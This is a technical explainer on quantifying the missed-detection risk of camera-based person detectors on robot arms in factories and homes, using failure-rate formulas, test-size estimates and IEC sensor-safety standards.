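If frames were independent, twelve of them would give 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour at one demand an hour, which is low enough for PL e. A detector that misses a quarter of the people in its test would then qualify for the most dangerous machines after 1.2 seconds of video at 10 frames a second. This result is a good reason to doubt that the frames are independent.

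Pai explains why they often aren't. A trained model that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input. Chance enters only through the inputs it happens to receive. Pai therefore defines the probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) Pr(x)

where the sum covers all possible inputs x, 1_f(x) is 1 if the model's response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs. Nine nearly identical pictures of a kneeling worker, like those of the child sitting still behind a chair, will therefore probably produce the same mistake nine times.

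Suppose the detector always misses 1% of appearances and misses the others at random. The chance of overlooking someone can't fall below 1%, however many frames the system combines. At one approach an hour, that is a miss every 100 hours, a thousand times the PL b limit. To stay within the limit, the appearances that the detector always misses would have to account for fewer than one approach in 100,000. At the same hourly rate, 100,000 approaches take more than eleven years of continuous operation, and somebody will surely kneel beside the arm in that time.

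Kurzidem and colleagues say the nine-frame rule holds only if there are no systematic errors. The detector's trouble with carried boxes, unusual poses and unexpected clothing is systematic, so the nine-frame claim does not hold for the current detector. The team plans another round of development. Its other cameras and motion detector may help more here than extra frames would.

Pai's formula also shows why a detector can get worse when it moves from a factory to a kitchen with the same software. It still gets the same inputs wrong, but Pr(x), the probability of each input, changes. For example, a person on the floor is rare in a factory but common in a home with an infant.

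### The distance that nine frames cost

At 10 frames a second, the system waits 0.9 seconds, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second comes 1.44 metres closer in that time. DGUV assumes the same walking speed for three-dimensional detection zones. The arm also keeps moving during the wait. For the small arm in the factory example, the required separation grows from about 0.8 metres to 2.7 metres.

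Detection delay adds much more to the separation needed for a faster arm. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors for robots that work near people, describes an arm with a top speed of 5 metres per second that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100. The arm needs a separation of 0.236 metres, before allowances for how far a person can reach in and how accurately the sensor locates them. Adding 0.9 seconds to its reaction time would raise that to about 6.2 metres. The detector will usually find a person in the first frame or two, but if the safety claim relies on all nine frames, the separation has to allow for the time all nine take.

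A camera that takes 30 frames a second cuts the wait to 0.3 seconds. Its frames are also closer together and therefore more alike, which makes independence even less likely.

### The rate of missed demands

A calculation for either place also has to include the times when the robot is outside its operating domain. The rate of missed demands per hour is

H = D[(1 − q) m_in + q(1 − d) m_out]

with these terms:

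- D is the number of demands an hour.
- q is the share of demands that occur outside the domain.
- d is the chance that the robot recognises the domain exit and reaches a safe state in time.
- m_in and m_out are the chances that the system misses the person for the whole of a demand, inside and outside the domain.

*Assignment of safety integrity requirements* likewise keeps the demand rate separate from the target failure measure.

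The value q is the share of demands, not hours, that fall within the domain. A kitchen could be within its domain for 95% of the day and still have a q of 0.3, because the children and visitors who take it outside the domain may be the people who come closest to the robot.

### One limit for a factory and a home

The inputs in this example are invented, and only show how the calculation behaves. Suppose both robots have to meet PL d, which *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) describes as the common target for collaborative robots. Its ceiling is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Half of that, 5 × 10⁻⁷, goes to misses outside the domain. Each place has ten demands an hour, and outside the domain the detector misses one person in ten. Then

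10 × q × (1 − d) × 0.1 ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁷

so q(1 − d) must not exceed 5 × 10⁻⁷.

In the factory, enforcement keeps q at 0.001, so the robot may fail to recognise at most 1 in 2,000 of the demands that occur outside its domain. In the home, where far fewer conditions can be enforced, q is 0.3, so the robot may fail to recognise only about 1 in 600,000.

Each robot is allowed to miss one demand in 200,000 hours. The factory robot faces one demand every 100 hours and the home robot faces three every hour, so the home robot's failure rate per demand must be 300 times lower. Current recognition software is far from reliable enough. The best child recogniser in the test by Kireev and colleagues failed about one time in four.

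A factory can fail as well. If somebody tapes down the gate switch and every exit comes through that gate, d drops to zero. The factory then has a missed demand every 1,000 hours, a rate a thousand times the PL d ceiling. The tape probably also raises q, because people can now walk in while the arm is running.

Widening the domain doesn't solve the home's problem by itself. Suppose children cause a quarter of all demands, and the maker adds them to the domain. This reduces q from 0.3 to 0.05, but children are in the same danger as before, and any misses of children now count towards m_in. If the system misses one in 1,000 approaches by children, it misses 10 × 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.0025 demands an hour, which is 2,500 times the PL d ceiling.

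### Other inputs and harmless contact

The table shows how the permitted share of overlooked demands outside the domain changes with the inputs. Each row changes only what it names.

| Inputs | Factory may overlook | Home may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 600,000 |
| Two demands an hour instead of ten | 1 in 400 | 1 in 120,000 |
| The detector finds nobody outside its domain | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 6 million |
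| The target is PL b instead of PL d | 1 in 200 | 1 in 60,000 |
| A badly run factory (q = 0.01) and a careful household (q = 0.05) | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Only one missed demand in 1,000 can injure someone | 1 in 2 | 1 in 600 |

If a change affects both places equally, the home robot's task remains 300 times as hard as the factory robot's. In the fifth row, the gap shrinks to a factor of five because q changes, and q is the only value that differs between the two places.

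The last row has the largest effect. It multiplies the rate of missed demands by the share that could cause injury, which is smaller for a gentler robot. One in 600 is still hard to achieve for a monitor that has to recognise children, but a door contact or a depth sensor might achieve it for the exits it can detect. The maker should count the benefit of milder injuries only once. They may already have lowered the required Performance Level in the risk assessment, and counting them again here would make the robot look safer than it is.

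For the laundry robot that works in an empty home, harmless contact can replace the monitor entirely. Its domain contains no people, so every demand is outside it and q is 1. Suppose a person is within the robot's reach once in 100 working hours, and each time the robot neither recognises that it is outside its domain nor detects the person. That gives 0.01 missed demands an hour. To stay within the PL d ceiling, no more than one contact in 10,000 may cause injury. Engineers can investigate this strict requirement with force sensors and artificial limbs instead of testing on children.

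### Sixty million demands without a miss

The other half of the limit covers misses inside the domain. At ten demands an hour, m_in must be below about 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one miss in 20 million demands. The home's limit on m_in is slightly looser, because only 70% of its demands occur inside the domain.

If a test of N independent demands produces no misses, it shows with 95% confidence that the miss probability is below m when

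(1 − m)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, or N ≈ 3/m

For m = 5 × 10⁻⁸, N is about 60 million. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 95 million. A test the size of Fraunhofer's, with 7,532 people, could show only that the miss rate is below about one in 2,500, even if the detector missed nobody and every person counted as an independent trial.

At ten demands an hour, 60 million demands would take one robot 6 million hours, or 685 years of continuous operation. A fleet of ten thousand home robots, each working two hours a day, would reach the total in 300 days. Parked robots could collect some of this data safely, within the limits already described.

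The test also needs a reference, such as human reviewers or fixed sensors, to establish whether a person was present in each case. If the reference overlooks one person in 10,000, and the detector misses exactly those people, the test will record no misses. The reference therefore has to be extremely reliable or fail in different situations from the detector, and neither is easy to show for cases such as a child under a blanket.

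The factory's clearest advantage is in testing whether the robot recognises domain exits. To show that the factory robot overlooks no more than 1 in 2,000 exits, engineers need about 6,000 trials without a failure. They can stage many of these trials by opening the gate or switching off a lamp. The home robot needs about 1.8 million trials, and many of its exits involve children, visitors or people asleep on the floor.

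### What counts as an independent test

*Reliability testing* (2023), from the international standards body for electrical equipment (IEC), provides standard plans for testing whether a failure rate meets a requirement. These plans assume a constant failure rate, which suits many electronic parts. But a person detector's failure rate changes with the people in front of it, so the maker has to decide what counts as one test.

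Single frames are too small a unit of evidence, as the nine-frame rule shows, so it is better to count each approach to the robot. *COVR's Test Safety Related Sensor System* (2020), a protocol for robot cells, checks a sensor system's response time, how accurately it measures a worker's position and speed, and whether it detects a worker falling to the ground. But approaches can also repeat one another. Forty visits to the robot by one toddler in one evening, in the same pyjamas and past the same chair, provide much less evidence than visits by forty different children.

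For homes, the calculation must also account for differences between one home and another, as the example of the fifty trial homes showed. Even if a maker finds no serious problem in 1,000 randomly chosen homes, up to 0.3% of all homes could still have one. If the detector misses 1% of approaches in those homes, they add 3 × 10⁻⁵ to the average miss rate, which is 600 times the limit. Ruling this out by testing alone would take about 600,000 homes.

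A factory supplier can avoid much of this by testing in the hall where the arm will work. The result then applies to that hall and its usual workers, but not to the next customer's hall or workers. A home robot maker sells mostly to homes where it has never run tests. If it retrains the detector in an update, it also can't simply add the old test results to the new ones.

### Performance Levels and detection capability

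The calculations so far compare misses with the hourly rates for Performance Levels. Those rates mainly describe faults in control systems, not misses by a detector that is working properly.

Engineers have disagreed about whether Performance Levels apply to missed detections. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016), a paper on field robots, hypothesised that the levels don't directly apply to detection algorithms, because they concern functional safety and not performance. A maker could then meet a Performance Level by showing that the sensor and software run correctly, even if the detector often misses people. This reading of the standard may be defensible, but it gives a worker beside the arm little protection.

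*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) describes another approach, which treats a sensor's coverage separately from its probability of failure, then combines the two into a measure of overall performance. For a person detector, this would make poor detection visible even when the hardware is good. Suppose the electronics fail dangerously once in a million hours, but the detector misses one approach in 1,000. At ten approaches an hour, it misses one every 100 hours on average, so the excellent electronics make almost no difference to the risk.

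The specification IEC TS 62998-1 (2019) addresses this problem for sensors that protect people, with particular attention to whether they detect reliably under different environmental conditions. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), whose Slovenian title means "safety of machinery", is the draft of the standard that will replace it. According to the draft, general functional safety standards give too little guidance on preventing a sensor from missing an object under certain conditions. It sets limits for the loss of detection capability caused by environmental interference and gives, in an annex, the demand rates behind such figures, which is a step the nine-frame calculation lacks.

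IEC TS 62998-3 (2023) adds requirements for machine learning. A manufacturer must use training data of sufficient quality, check how the data affect detection, and make its tests represent the intended use. The algorithm must also keep within the stated response time. The 2026 draft defines a "failure to danger" as a failure that leaves the sensor unable to perform its safety function within that time. A nine-frame system that first detects someone in the ninth frame therefore succeeds only if the manufacturer has included that wait in the response time.

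Neither the 2019 specification nor the draft covers "proven in use" arguments, in which a maker relies on a component's record in service. A maker with millions of hours from a fleet of home robots would have to justify using that record in some other way.

The draft also limits its definition of a loss of detection capability to failures to detect "within the limits of use" that the manufacturer specifies. These limits serve much the same purpose as an operating domain, so the definition covers m_in but not m_out. If a manufacturer specifies adults only, a missed toddler isn't a loss of detection capability under the draft. An annex gives children's body sizes and describes their behaviour, but it is informative, so it doesn't require the manufacturer to include children.
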